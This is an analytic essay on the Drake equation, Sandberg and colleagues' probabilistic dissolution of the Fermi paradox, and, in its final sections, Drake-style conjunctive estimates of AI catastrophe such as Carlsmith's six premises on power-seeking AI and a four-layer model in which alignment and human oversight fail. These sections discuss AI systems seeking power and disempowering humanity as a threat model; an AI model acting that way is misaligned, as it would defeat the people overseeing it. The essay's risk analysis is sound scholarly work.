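The step about life is a bad one, because the fact that SETI would otherwise be pointless is no reason to think that life is common. People also hoped the equation would help them judge whether SETI is pointless. The new factor suits people who run telescopes, but it has a drawback that Gertz does not discuss. It gives up the division of labour by combining everything unknown into one number, so a chemist who discovered how life began would have no separate factor to update.

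His charge that the equation hinders thinking is plausible but hard to prove. He points out that early searchers ignored red dwarfs, which make up two-thirds to three-quarters of the stars in our part of the galaxy, and that the equation leaves out probes and civilisations that spread. Drake did say that his thinking was "based on the history of the solar system and life on Earth", which is the kind of preconception that Currie warns about. But Drake chose two Sun-like stars for Project Ozma the year before he wrote the equation, so at most the equation helped to preserve a preference that astronomers already had.

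### Ćirković's demand for models

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković is harsher. In a 2019 essay for Capeia, he wrote that invoking the equation is now "largely an admission of failure". He meant the failure to develop a theory of what to look for, not the failure to find anyone, which he thought it foolish to have expected so soon. He suspected that some authors include the equation only because they fear that a text without mathematics will not look scientific.

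Ćirković complains that each fraction is shorthand for processes that nobody has modelled. To find the number of habitable planets, he would have researchers subtract the rate at which planets stop being habitable from the rate at which they become so, then add up the result over the whole volume and history of the galaxy. The Drake equation would then be a rule of thumb that researchers could derive from the model. He says those who keep citing or rewriting the equation without offering any deeper theory should "put up" or "shut up", though he exempts authors who use it to provoke new ideas.

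Ćirković's earlier paper, *The Temporal Aspect of the Drake Equation and SETI*, explains why history matters. It describes a hypothetical galaxy 12 billion years old in which some lethal process, perhaps bursts of gamma rays, kept complex life to one suitable planet in a million for the first 11 billion years. The process then died down, and complex life appeared on 90% of suitable planets. Averaging over the galaxy's whole history, as Sagan did for star formation, gives a fraction about a twelfth of today's. With Ćirković's other values, and civilisations that we could communicate with for 100,000 years, using the average gives about four civilisations, while the correct calculation gives 45.

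A factor of twelve is small compared with the spread in published estimates of N. Where the rates are unknown, a model's estimate is also no better than a guess, since adding up an unknown rate over the history of the galaxy gives another unknown. The model's advantage is that it raises questions astronomers can investigate, such as how often gamma-ray bursts occurred and how much damage they would do. Tarter and Wright say the purpose of the equation is to raise such questions, and Ćirković arrives at them by breaking down one of its factors.

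Ćirković's strongest evidence is that researchers largely ignored a correction to the equation. In 1980 Walters and colleagues revised it to allow for civilisations that colonise other stars. Ćirković says that few people cited the revision until recently, and that nobody used it to justify a search. By contrast, cosmologists had to change almost all of their formulae after they discovered dark energy in 1998. If SETI researchers had been working from the Drake equation, they would probably have cared more about a large error in it.

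### Evidence that the equation guided research

The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Nadia Drake that attempts to improve on the equation are "just validating its worth", and Wright likewise thinks that all the critiques and repairs vindicate it. But people also write a great deal about bad ideas, so this attention doesn't show that the equation is a good one. By this argument, only a lack of attention could count against the equation, since praise, correction and attack would all count in its favour.

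Haufe sets a more demanding standard in his own book on what makes scientific ideas promising. According to Schindler and Duerr's *Chris Haufe's Fruitfulness* (2025), he ties fruitfulness to the unexpected production of "multiple families of solvable problems". They object that he says little about what makes a problem solvable, but the standard is still useful here. Rewriting the Drake equation would not meet it, because the new versions mostly contain the same unknowns. The discovery of planets around other stars might meet it if the equation had led astronomers to look for them, but it probably didn't, at least not at the start. Otto Struve published a way to find such planets from the motion of their stars in 1952, nine years before he heard about the equation at Green Bank.

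Better evidence would be a decision that came out differently because of the equation. A historian might look for a search whose designers used an estimate of N to decide how many stars to observe, a plan dropped because the calculation gave a discouraging result, or a biologist who took up a problem after seeing it listed as a factor in the equation. Counting mentions is not enough. Ćirković says in his earlier paper that the equation figures "very prominently" in SETI research proposals, but if he is right that some authors include it for show, many of those proposals would have been the same without it. Sandberg and colleagues say that it has played a prominent role in debates over whether SETI is rational, but this shows influence on the argument about searching more than on the searches.

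Personal testimony is not much clearer on whether the equation directs research. After Drake's death in 2022, the investor Yuri Milner wrote in Scientific American's *Frank Drake's Courageous Questions Live On* that a whole scientific field had grown from "that simple line of symbols". He then named the three things that inspired him to found Breakthrough Listen, a large search programme: talking to Stephen Hawking, moving into a house that a SETI pioneer had once owned, and visiting the Arecibo telescope with Drake. He did not list the equation, though it may have reached him indirectly, because as a child he repeatedly read a book by Iosif Shklovsky and Sagan that contains a version of it.

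Some important searches do not depend on the equation. Wright led one that examined about 100,000 galaxies for the waste heat of enormous structures. It found around 50 candidates for further study but no clear sign of technology. As Ćirković notes, such a search looks for a few extremely advanced civilisations and does not require N to be large. Wright also expects that further work on the equation will probably not yield significant new insight into how to search.

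The Green Bank meeting remains the best example of the equation directing research, though the evidence for this is largely Drake's recollections. Later decades are better documented. Wright describes a SETI bibliography with over 2,000 entries, about half of which have never been cited. A historian could find the original proposals for the searches listed there and count how many would have changed if the proposers had believed in a different value of N; very few would have, if Gertz is right.

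## The view that the equation is sound once its uncertainty is calculated

Most of the equation's critics and defenders agree that nobody should put much trust in the value of N. Sandberg and colleagues attribute the problem to how people calculate it. If a factor might be anything from one in ten to one in a trillion, an astronomer who enters 0.1 is claiming to know far more than anyone does. Sandberg and colleagues would give each factor a probability distribution, calculate the resulting distribution of N, and report that instead of a single number. Others have since applied the method to different chains of unmeasured steps, including those that could lead to catastrophe from AI, but it is best known for its use on the Fermi paradox.

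### The Fermi paradox

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The paradox named after him starts from the argument that the galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of a civilisation around each one should produce a great many. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2018) adds that any civilisation that arose millions of years ago would have had ample time to colonise the galaxy. Yet nobody has seen any sign of one. Fermi may not have meant to raise a paradox. Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015) points out that he never published anything on interstellar travel, and reports Robert Gray's case that people have misunderstood him.

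People have proposed many explanations for why we see no sign of other civilisations, including that they hide or destroy themselves before they can travel. Sandberg and colleagues object that any such explanation would have to apply to almost every civilisation. If the galaxy would otherwise contain 10,000 civilisations and 99% of them destroy themselves, a hundred remain. They argue that no such explanation is needed, because nobody had good grounds for expecting many civilisations.

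### Nine unknown factors

The argument starts with an invented example. Suppose that the chance of a civilisation arising around a given star is the product of nine factors. All anyone knows about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The natural point estimate for each is the midpoint, 0.1. Multiplying the nine estimates gives a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it has none is then about 3.7 × 10^-44, and anyone who trusted this calculation would find an empty galaxy baffling.

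Sandberg and colleagues then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing each of the nine factors at random from its range and calculating the result. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs.

Both calculations give an average of 100 civilisations, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But the number varies enormously between simulated galaxies. If all nine factors come out close to 0.2, the galaxy has about 51,000 civilisations, and a few draws like that pull up the mean. About four in five simulated galaxies have fewer than 100 civilisations, and half have fewer than about nine. Similarly, a galaxy that is equally likely to have 200 civilisations or none has 100 on average but is empty half the time.

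The simulation draws one set of values for the whole galaxy. If it drew a separate set for each star, the differences between stars would average out, and the chance of an empty galaxy would return to 3.7 × 10^-44. The 21% chance therefore comes entirely from uncertainty about values that all the stars share. Drake's classroom exercise with guesses at L blurred the distinction between this shared uncertainty and variation from star to star.

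### Resampling the published guesses

Sandberg and colleagues based the first of their two real analyses on published estimates. They picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The mean N was 53 million and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below 1. In 10% of the results, N was below 10^-10, which the researchers take to mean that humanity is alone in the observable universe. By contrast, 64% of the published estimates of N itself were above 100.

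The 30% figure is fairly stable, with a confidence interval from 27% to 52%, but the 10% figure is unstable, with an interval from 0.2% to 20%, probably because it depends on a few very low guesses. In a Q&A about the paper, Sandberg says that five published estimates of fl, the factor for life, lie between 10^-30 and 10^-5, while the rest lie between 0.001 and 1.

An obvious objection is that recombining guesses only produces more guesses. Sandberg replies that the result describes the range of opinion among people who have studied the question, not the galaxy itself. He also thinks the published ranges are too narrow and too optimistic, so using them makes his case harder to prove. That is a reasonable reply to anyone who relies on this literature to say that the galaxy must be full, but it gives no one else a reason to believe the 30%.

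### The authors' own ranges

For the second analysis, they chose the distributions themselves. Six of the seven are log-uniform, meaning that each order of magnitude in the range is equally likely. L, for example, is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 billion and 10 billion years.

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R* | 1 to 100 stars a year |
| fp | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | 0.1 to 1 |
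| fl | calculated from a model of how life starts |
| fi | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | 0.01 to 1 |
| L | 100 to 10 billion years |

Sandberg calls these ranges "to some degree a caricature of current knowledge". He suspects that fi, the factor for intelligence, may be as uncertain as fl, and says he kept its range narrow to make the graphs readable.

To get fl, they treated the start of life as a chemical accident that happens at random. It occurs at a rate λ for each unit of volume and time, in a volume V of suitable chemicals, over a period t. The product λVt is the number of times life should start on a planet, and the chance that it starts at least once is:

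fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Life appears on about one planet in a thousand if λVt is 0.001, on 63% of planets if it is 1, and on practically all of them if it is 10 or more.

They then asked how far off an estimate of each quantity could be. The time available might be ten million years or ten billion, a range of three orders of magnitude. The volume might be whole oceans or only thin films and pockets of brine, which adds 20 or more orders of magnitude. The rate is far more uncertain than either, because it depends on how many molecular parts had to come together by chance.

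They illustrate the last point with protein folding. A protein of moderate size would need far more than 10^200 times the present age of the universe to find its folded shape by trying arrangements at random. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured ones that do. There was no evolution before life began, so the first step may have required a comparably long random search, or there may have been a chemical short cut that nobody has yet identified.

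Sandberg and colleagues concluded that λVt is uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude. They gave it a log-normal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of one start of life per planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Under this distribution, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is between 10^-50 and 10^50.

With a spread that wide, only about 2% of the probability falls on values of fl between 1% and 99%. The distribution gives roughly equal odds to a galaxy where life starts almost everywhere and one where it almost never starts. The optimistic half includes the possibility that life appears within minutes in any puddle of the right chemicals, which Sandberg doubts anybody believes. Sandberg and his colleagues chose a median of one because it made their conclusion harder to reach.

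The resulting mean for N is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that N is below 1 and a 38% chance that it is below 10^-10. Because N is an average, a value below 1 does not guarantee an empty galaxy. Over the whole distribution, though, the chance that N is below 1 differs from the chance that the galaxy is empty by about one percentage point, so the paper uses the former, which is simpler.

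They also set every factor except fl to the most optimistic value in the literature, with no uncertainty. The chance that N is below 1 was still 41%, so uncertainty about how life starts is enough alone to produce the result.

### Silence as evidence

So far the calculation leaves out the fact that nobody has detected any aliens. Sandberg and colleagues included it using Bayes' rule, which reduces the probability of each value of N according to how surprising the non-detection would be if that value were true. They did this separately for four kinds of non-detection.

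| Observation | Chance N < 1 | Chance N < 10^-10 | Median fl | Median L (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None taken into account | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% | 3 × 10^-6 | 450,000 |
| No civilisation using a whole galaxy's energy, in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% | 4 × 10^-19 | 900,000 |
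| No sign that anyone has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | 3 × 10^-38 | 1 million |

The paper's formula for the third row has a mistake. If civilisations are scattered at random, the expected number within a distance d is 4π(N/V)d³/3, where V is now the volume of the galaxy. The chance of finding none is e raised to minus that number, but the paper prints one minus this quantity, which is the chance of finding at least one.

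The error would matter greatly if anyone used the formula as printed. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) gives a stellar density that implies about 3,400 stars within 18 parsecs. If one star in a thousand has a civilisation, the chance of finding nobody is about 3%, and if one in a million does, it is 99.7%. The printed formula gives 97% and 0.3% instead, so finding nobody would be evidence that civilisations are common. The published results move in the right direction, so the error is probably a misprint.

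The searches for signals so far barely change the answer. In comments on the paper by Sandberg and colleagues that appeared on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jason Wright repeats Jill Tarter's comparison that drawing conclusions from these searches is like dipping a drinking glass into the ocean and deciding that there cannot be many fish.

The 99.6% comes from an argument about settlement. Settling the whole galaxy would take around ten million years by most estimates, a small fraction of the galaxy's age, so a single expanding civilisation should have arrived here long ago. The strength of this argument depends on whether people would recognise a settled galaxy if they lived in one. If there is an even chance that they would not, the 99.6% drops to roughly two in three.

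In every row of the table, fl falls much further than L because its range is much wider. Suppose an observation shows that the product of fl and L must be at least 20 orders of magnitude below its highest value. L's range spans only eight orders, so fl must account for at least twelve. In the settlement row, L does not change because the formula depends on N divided by L, which is the rate at which civilisations appear, and L cancels out.

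Sandberg and colleagues find this reassuring, because if the silence is mainly evidence that life seldom starts, it is only weak evidence about how long humanity will last. Some people had taken the silence as a bad sign for humanity because they thought civilisations were common but short-lived. Sandberg and colleagues add that their conclusion would no longer follow if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the early steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

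### Maccone and the log-normal distribution

Sandberg and colleagues had to choose a distribution for each factor. The SETI researcher Claudio Maccone had argued in 2010 that the shape of the answer hardly depends on such choices. Kipping and Lewis (2024) summarise his reasoning in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*. Anyone can make the Drake equation longer by splitting its factors, for instance by adding the fraction of living planets that develop multicellular life. Because N is the product of these factors, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, almost regardless of their individual distributions, provided that none dominates. The logarithm of N should therefore follow a bell curve, which makes N log-normal.

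The argument gives only the shape of the distribution for N. A log-normal distribution centred on a million civilisations and one centred on a millionth of a civilisation have the same shape, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. The theorem's conditions also fail in the case Sandberg and colleagues describe. There are only seven factors, and one is far more uncertain than the others. Sandberg and colleagues note that their distribution for N has two humps, because fl is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Splitting the factors further would help only if the new ones were independent, which is doubtful for steps in a single history.

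In *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021), David Kipping corrected another part of the argument. The log-normal distribution describes belief about the average number of civilisations. The actual number at a given moment follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events, and its scatter around the average is tiny compared with the uncertainty about that average.

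### The fine-tuning argument

Kipping and Geraint Lewis later used a much shorter version of the equation to argue that SETI is unlikely to succeed. They imagine the galaxy as a fixed number of seats, such as stars, each of which can hold one civilisation. Civilisations appear in empty seats at one rate and disappear from occupied seats at another. When the two balance, the fraction of seats occupied is:

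F = λ / (1 + λ)

Here λ is the rate of appearance divided by the rate of disappearance, not the chemical rate in the model of how life starts. If λ is 0.001, about one seat in a thousand is occupied; if it is 1, half are; and if it is 1,000, nearly all are. F, the fraction of seats occupied, is between about 9% and 91% only when λ is between 0.1 and 10. If λ could fall anywhere in a range of a hundred orders of magnitude, it would be a coincidence for it to fall within those two.

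Kipping and Lewis borrow an illustration from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined adding an unknown chemical to a long row of beakers of water. One would expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or in nearly none. It would dissolve in half only if the slightly different temperatures of the beakers happened to fall in exactly the range that decides whether it dissolves. Kipping and Lewis show that a log-uniform prior on λ leads to the same expectation about the galaxy, putting most of the probability near F = 0 and F = 1.

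Kipping and Lewis rule out a full galaxy because nobody has found any other civilisation, and because the Earth itself had no technology for most of its history. That leaves people who expect SETI to succeed with a narrow range of values for λ. It can be no higher than about 1, and because modern surveys examine between 1,000 and 10,000 targets, it has to be well above about one in 10,000. Kipping and Lewis see no reason why it should not be 10^-30, in which case a survey of every star in the galaxy would have only a 10^-19 chance of success.

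How narrow that range is depends on how low λ could go. If λ could be anything from 10^-8 to 1, the four orders of magnitude that optimists need make up half of the possible range on a log scale. If it could be as low as 10^-100, they make up 4%. With no lower limit, their share is zero, but then the log-uniform prior is no longer a probability distribution, because its total cannot equal 1. Kipping and Lewis say there is no sensible lower limit at present, so their pessimism depends on an unknown value.

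Kipping had himself raised a similar problem in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), where he showed that a prior commonly used for the start of life is not objective, because the results depend strongly on its arbitrarily chosen limits. The fine-tuning argument is still a fair reply to someone who is confident that a search will succeed, but it is weak support for confidence that a search will fail. The two authors also want SETI to have dedicated resources.

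### How much depends on one distribution

Sandberg and colleagues' result has a similar weakness. They tested the result by raising the median of λVt by ten orders of magnitude and found that this made little difference, but ten orders of magnitude is only a fifth of the standard deviation they had chosen. The table shows the results of larger changes to their assumption about how life starts, with their ranges for the other six factors unchanged.

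| Assumption about the start of life | Chance N < 1 | Chance N < 10^-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 1 start per planet, spread of 50 orders (the paper's choice) | 52% | 38% |
| Same spread, median of 10^50 | 23% | 10% |
| Same spread, median of 10^-50 | 84% | 77% |
| Median of 1, spread of 5 orders | 31% | under 1% |
| fl log-uniform from 0.001 to 1, like fi | 26% | 0 |
| fl equal to 1 | 10% | 0 |

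Their claim about the galaxy holds up well. Even if life starts on every habitable planet, there is a one-in-ten chance that N is below 1, mostly because civilisations may not stay detectable for long. That chance is too high for such a result to be a paradox. Their claim about the observable universe depends almost entirely on the extremely wide distribution for fl, and it no longer holds when fl has the same range as fi.

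Lumina, a company that sells software for this kind of modelling, rebuilt the calculation and reached a similar conclusion. Its staff thought the range for the start of life was implausibly large, but they found a substantial chance of an empty galaxy, from 17% to 84%, in every model they tried that included uncertainty. The 84% came from a second version of the paper's model, with separate ranges for λ, V and t. That version gives a 16% chance that life starts on nearly every habitable planet and an 84% chance that it starts on almost none. The 17% came from assuming that life starts on exactly 16% of habitable planets. The average fl is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from whether the planets share a single unknown outcome, as in the example with nine factors.

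Lumina tried to reproduce the 52% but got 48%, probably because its model measures the spread of 50 in natural logarithms, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude.

Spahn and Teufl used the same general method in November 2026 with very different ranges. In their model, planets pass at random from no life to primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age", and can fall back. They calculated an upper limit on the chance that a signal from within 500 light years had reached the Earth during the roughly 65 years in which people could have detected it. Across 100,000 random combinations of values, the median was under 0.42, or under 0.06 when they assumed that planets generally take about as long as the Earth did to produce a civilisation.

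Spahn and Teufl therefore agree with Sandberg and colleagues that silence is unsurprising, but for other reasons. They let the average wait for life to begin vary from a million to ten billion years, a range of four orders of magnitude, where Sandberg and colleagues allow 200. They also assume that civilisations last between 10 and 10,000 years on average, whereas Sandberg and colleagues allow up to ten billion. With these ranges, the combinations of values that make silence the expected outcome tend to be those in which civilisations are short-lived. Silence is then a bad sign for our own future, as Sandberg and colleagues said it could be if the start of life were less uncertain. Spahn and Teufl call their own ranges "certainly arbitrary".

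### Whether a guessed distribution is better than a guessed number

A guessed distribution is good enough for attacking the Fermi paradox. Anyone who finds the silence paradoxical has to believe that N is probably large, which requires some reason to think that fl is not tiny. Sandberg and colleagues only have to show that nobody has such a reason. Their discussion of chemistry does this fairly well, and would even if their choice of 50 orders of magnitude were badly wrong.

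A range can still understate the uncertainty. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, takes the fractions in the equation to lie between 0.1 and 1, on the ground that each step depends on the one before. Intelligence does require life, but that does not show that at least a tenth of planets with life produce intelligence. A range this narrow is open to nearly the same objection as a point estimate.

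A distribution also requires more information than a range, because it specifies how likely each value is. Suppose two people know only that fl lies between 10^-30 and 1. One treats all values as equally likely, which gives a 0.1% chance that fl is below 0.001. The other treats all orders of magnitude as equally likely, which gives a 90% chance. Both could say that their choice expresses ignorance. The second choice seems more sensible for a quantity that may depend on a long series of chemical accidents, but that is a judgement about chemistry and cannot be derived from the mathematics.

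Earth, the only planet known to have life, provides little evidence of how often life starts. *Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) found that any conclusion about this depends most on the prior. Life did appear early in Earth's history, and Kipping's 2020 analysis found that this favours a fast process over a slow one by a factor of at least three, which would raise an even chance to at least 75%. But *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) concluded that the early start does not rule out pessimistic values. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, only planets where life began early would have intelligent observers.

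The figure of 52% therefore has much the same standing as Sagan's million civilisations. Sandberg and his colleagues were more careful about what they did not know, but the figure still comes from a guess, and stating it to two digits makes it look more precise than it is. Sandberg more or less accepts this, describing the result as "a statement about knowledge and priors, not a measurement" and agreeing that it is "armchair astrobiology". Wright thinks the conclusion is "hardly novel", since people have known from the beginning that N might be close to zero. He adds that the paper also leaves open very large values of N, which he considers an equally good reason to keep searching.

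A distribution has one clear advantage over a single number: there is a rule for updating it when evidence arrives. Lumina calculated how finding microbes on Saturn's moon Titan would change the estimates of N, assuming that life had started there independently. The chance that N is below 1 would fall from 48.5% in one version of the model and 84% in the other to 6.6% in both, because a second origin of life so close to the first would practically eliminate the values of fl on which the two versions differed.

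## Equations of the same form for catastrophe from AI

Several people have estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI much as Drake estimated N. They list the steps that would lead to it, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Their equations are conjunctive models, in which the outcome happens only if every listed step does. People often call the result P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it, so each figure reflects one person's subjective assessment.

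In the Drake equation, a very large L can make up for a very small fl. That cannot happen in the equations for AI catastrophe, because every factor is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the result is never higher than the smallest factor.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he was a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems outside human control would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from having power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He argued that such systems would tend to seek power by default, because power is useful for almost any objective.

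| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
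| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Like Drake's fractions, each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. For instance, the 40% for the fifth premise is the chance of total disempowerment given that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. It would be much lower if nothing had gone wrong yet.

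Treating failures as independent when they are not can produce probabilities that are far too small. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. Ten such techniques would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they all failed for the same reason.

Carlsmith gave reasons for most of his numbers. He put the chance that the second premise was false at 20%, mainly because collections of specialised systems that do not plan might do most of the work people want. He put the chance that the fourth was false at 35%, partly because he expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. He gave less support for some of the other numbers. The 65% for the first premise came from investigations at Open Philanthropy, expert opinion and his own forecast, which he did not defend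 in the report, and he said he hadn't thought very much about the sixth premise.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. Faster progress in AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because setting the first premise to 100% gives only 7.9%, and setting the second to 100% as well gives 9.9%. He had probably become more pessimistic about some of the later premises too, though the changes need not have been large. Values of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% give 10.4%, twice the original estimate.

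Carlsmith acknowledged that the result was unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also described the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could disempower humanity without all six premises being true. He published numbers anyway because he thought they would make disagreement more productive than a phrase like "significant risk".

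A range from 1% to 40% is very narrow beside the eleven orders of magnitude in published estimates of N. Sandberg and colleagues had a specific reason, from chemistry, to consider values of fl as low as 10^-30. Nobody has a comparable theory of how often societies lose control of their AI systems, and people relying on judgement seldom write down a probability of one in a billion. The narrower range therefore doesn't show that people know more about the future of AI than about aliens.

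### Four layers of protection

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, approached the question from the other end and asked how humanity might survive. They described four layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
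- Alignment: extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough for survival, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. Writing T, C, A and O for the failure of each layer, and a vertical bar for "given that", the formula is:

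P(doom) = P(T) × P(C | T) × P(A | T and C) × P(O | T, C and A)

If each layer has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin up to four times, with humanity surviving as soon as one toss lands heads. They also calculated this chance for several imaginary people with different views.

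| Imaginary estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist thinks each layer is nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and the difference compounds over the four layers. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of only about three, but the paper mistakenly says that the optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely.

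Cappelen and colleagues conclude that fairly conservative inputs give a risk of at least 5%. This depends heavily on what counts as conservative, and nothing in the formula makes a 50% chance that each layer works a more cautious choice than a 70% chance. If all four layers are equally reliable, the product falls below 5% once each has a better than 53% chance of working. It is 2.6% if each has a 60% chance and 0.8% if each has a 70% chance.

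They make a more useful argument with fewer numbers. Suppose someone is 80% confident that one of the two plateaus will keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. To bring the risk below 5%, that person must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if the plateaus failed. This shows which claims optimists have to defend, but it doesn't show that the risk is above 5%.

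The 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5% but does not confirm it, because the two are probabilities of different events. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years. They also count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, as well as extinction.

Two commentaries on the paper disagree about which way its estimate might be wrong. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that even someone with no information should get more than 6.25%, because people would probably need aligned AI to do much of the overseeing. Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, points out that humanity might survive in some way missing from the list, which would make the figure too high. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubt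 that it overestimates by much. The true risk need not lie between Carlsmith's lower bound and their upper bound, since each is a bound only if its inputs are right.

Other equations vary the pattern. The writer Rohit Krishnan modelled his "Strange equation" openly on Drake's, and in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* he multiplies nine factors using figures that he cheerfully admits to making up. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds two products together:

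p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance of transformative AI, p2 is the chance that it takes over, p3 is the chance that it is badly aligned, and p4 is the chance that people cannot correct it even though it is well aligned. Either of the last two faults is enough for doom. Setting all four to 50% gives an 18.75% chance of doom, three times the result for the four layers.

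### Bates's survey

All these calculations use a point estimate for each factor, which Sandberg and colleagues had criticised in SETI. In 2022 Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, applied their alternative to AI in an essay contest entry. The contest's sponsor, a philanthropic body called the Future Fund, wanted arguments that might change its views. It put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction.

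For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates searched online forums for models that set out every step and gave each a probability. He found only Carlsmith's, along with ten reviews of it that supplied different numbers. He dropped the first premise, because the contest assumed someone had invented AGI, and removed the 2070 deadline. He also added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give the AI a catastrophic task. He then surveyed people from online communities that discuss AI risk and received 42 responses, 14 from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert.

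| Step, if the earlier steps happen | All | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
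| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

To account for the uncertainty, Bates used the method that Sandberg and colleagues had applied to published guesses for the Drake equation. He picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%. He concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and gave 1.6% as his best single estimate.

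He explained the drop from 18.7% by pointing out that high and low draws do not cancel out. If four steps come out at 60% and the fifth at 10%, their product is 1.3%. A high draw on the sixth step cannot raise that product, because a probability cannot exceed 100%, so one low draw at any step is enough to make the whole result low.

This correctly describes how most of the draws behave, but it does not mean that catastrophe is less likely than the point estimates imply.

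### The mean and the median

Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The four combinations are equally likely, and they give probabilities of catastrophe of 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.81. The median is 0.09 and the mean is 0.25.

An example with 400 imaginary planets, 100 for each combination, shows which of these is the probability of catastrophe. On average, there is one catastrophe in the first group of 100, nine in each of the next two groups, and 81 in the last. That makes 100 catastrophes on 400 planets, so someone who does not know which kind of planet they live on should put the risk at 25%.

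Using a point estimate for each step would have given the same answer, since the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. In general, the mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, so replacing a point estimate with a spread of values around the same mean does not change the probability of a single event. The spread makes the typical case safer and a few cases much more dangerous, and these effects exactly cancel.

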